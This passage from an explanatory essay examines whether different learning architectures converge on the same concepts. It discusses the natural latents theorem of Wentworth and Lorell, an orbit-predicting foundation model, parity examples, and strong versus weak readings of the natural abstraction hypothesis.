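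All three learners have different concepts but give the same probability to every pair of reports, so no further reports of this kind can show which is right. Someone who knows only the second report has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first, out of a possible 1 bit. The learners' choices must come from something other than the data, such as the bias of their architectures.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a more realistic case, a model that predicts the paths of planets accurately. The researchers tested whether it had learned Newton's mechanics by seeing how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. The model did not favour Newtonian forces. When they searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they found a law that made no physical sense.

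This shows that accurate prediction doesn't require Newton's concepts. The architecture may not be responsible, because the model's training data and objective could also explain the result. Among the models the researchers tested, those that did better on such tests also did better when trained further on new tasks that depended on the same laws. New tasks can therefore distinguish between concepts that fit the original data equally well.

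### What natural latents guarantee

Another reply to the argument from different codes defines abstractions by where information is available rather than by code length. Wentworth and Lorell do this with latents, quantities that a model uses to explain its observations. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent Bob uses.

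Both learners' latents must satisfy mediation, meaning that X1 and X2 are independent once we know the latent. Alice's latent must also satisfy redundancy, meaning that either X1 or X2 alone determines it. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it from any large enough chunk of the gas, and once we know it, learning the details of one chunk gives us almost no information about those of a distant chunk.

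The proof uses redundancy, which means that Alice's latent equals some function f1(X1) and also some function f2(X2). If we fix the value of Bob's latent, X1 and X2 become independent, but f1(X1) and f2(X2) are still always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent, because each meets the mediation condition. Alice's guarantee holds for both choices only if each observation determines her latent by itself.

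The theorem still works when the conditions hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin in two batches of 1,000, and its unknown bias is equally likely to have any value. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that, given the coin's bias, the uncertainty about that result is at most about 0.12 bits.

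The theorem does not involve architectures or code lengths, so if two networks meet its conditions, differences in their biases cannot prevent a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's. But the conditions still allow their concepts to differ in several ways.

A natural latent may not exist. In the two-sensor example, every combination of reports can occur, so only a constant function of the first report always equals a function of the second. A constant cannot explain why the reports usually agree. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when the learners' biases determine which latent they use.

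Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same observations. Suppose two bits are always equal. If the observations are the two bits, each reveals their shared value, which is a natural latent. Replacing the second bit with the XOR of the two preserves all the information, but the XOR is always 0, so nothing is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observations at different places or times. Many learners could agree on that division, but Wentworth and Lorell assume this agreement and do not prove it.

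A translation may exist but be hard to compute. Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents reveal more about which information learners need than about how they represent it. The networks that add numbers using different circles are an example.

The learner also has to find the latent. Suppose someone repeatedly picks two coins at random from a row of 100 and turns both over. The number of heads changes by 0 or 2 each time, so it stays odd or stays even. After many steps, this parity is the only information left about the starting arrangement. It is an exact natural latent between the early and late states, as energy approximately is for a gas. A recurrent network could track parity with one bit, but a transformer that reads all the coins in one pass would probably fail to learn it.

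Latents like this may be uncommon in practice because they are fragile. If an observer misreads each of 100 coins with 1% probability, the parity of the readings is correct only about 57% of the time. Small errors have much less effect on an estimate of a gas's average energy. The summaries that survive noise may therefore mostly have low sensitivity, which makes them easy for many architectures to learn. Architectures would then agree more on natural data than on arbitrary Boolean functions, though this argument is plausible but untested.

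### Selection by the same world

Successful architectures are not a random sample. Engineers keep the designs that work on real images and text, and evolution shaped human brains in the same physical world. Both processes could favour learners that find natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this. First, any latent that explains the connection between the observations contains at least as much information as the natural latent, so a system that can pass on only a little information would benefit from using the natural latent. Second, the natural latent contains all the information that every observation repeats, so it would suit a system that has to work when individual inputs are unreliable. They present these reasons as intuitions, without a theorem about learning.

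However, selection works only on the tasks that learners face. Transformers became widespread even though they struggle with parity and the flip-flop task. Humans and plain networks also tend to rank the simplicity of XOR and majority in opposite orders, so success in the same world has not given them the same simplicity biases.

Some human concepts may reflect the limits of human minds more than the structure of the world. Wentworth asks why almost all technical diagrams consist of parts joined by lines, and whether this form is natural for high-level descriptions. A commenter replies that people can follow only a few interacting causes at a time. Nobody explains with a diagram why methanol freezes at −98 °C instead of −96 °C, because the diagram would need too many arrows. A computer simulation can calculate the answer, and textbooks describe the simulation's code because people can understand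 the code.

Another commenter argues that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so they may be less natural for an AI. A network trained on human writing could still learn to predict how people use these words, but that agreement would come from human data, so it would not show that a learner without such data would form the same concepts.

### A strong and a weak reading

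Under a strong reading of the hypothesis, all learners draw their concepts from the same set, though a learner need not have every concept in it. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but should form the usual one after seeing some. Under a weak reading, capable learners with rich data share a large proportion of their concepts, and the rest can depend on architecture.

| Situation | Strong reading predicts | Weak reading predicts |
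|---|---|---|
| Two architectures learn from the same rich data | Rare and complex concepts match as well as common ones | Common concepts match better than rare or complex ones |
| Data are scarce | Some concepts are missing, but no alternatives take their place | Each architecture relies more on its own bias |
| Several models predict equally well | Learners choose the same model | Learners may choose different models |
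| Researchers make finer comparisons | Agreement persists | Agreement may fall |

The two-sensor example contradicts the strong reading of the hypothesis unless all learners share some further preference among the three explanations. One way to avoid the contradiction is to limit the claim to natural latents, where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem supports this narrower claim for learners that meet its conditions, but it doesn't establish how many human concepts are natural latents or which networks meet those conditions.

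The weak reading is harder to refute, because "capable", "rich" and "large" have no fixed meaning. Researchers can make it testable by choosing the architectures, the data and the measure of similarity in advance. The comparison of Pythia and Mamba came close to such a test.

Wentworth proposes a broader version of this research, which he calls the "mind-first" approach and describes as wide open. Researchers would train several architectures on data from physical systems, ideally images or video, and look for agreement in what the networks represent and how. If the data included systems like the row of coins, the weak reading would predict the clearest differences between architectures there, because one architecture may never learn a summary that another can track with a single bit.
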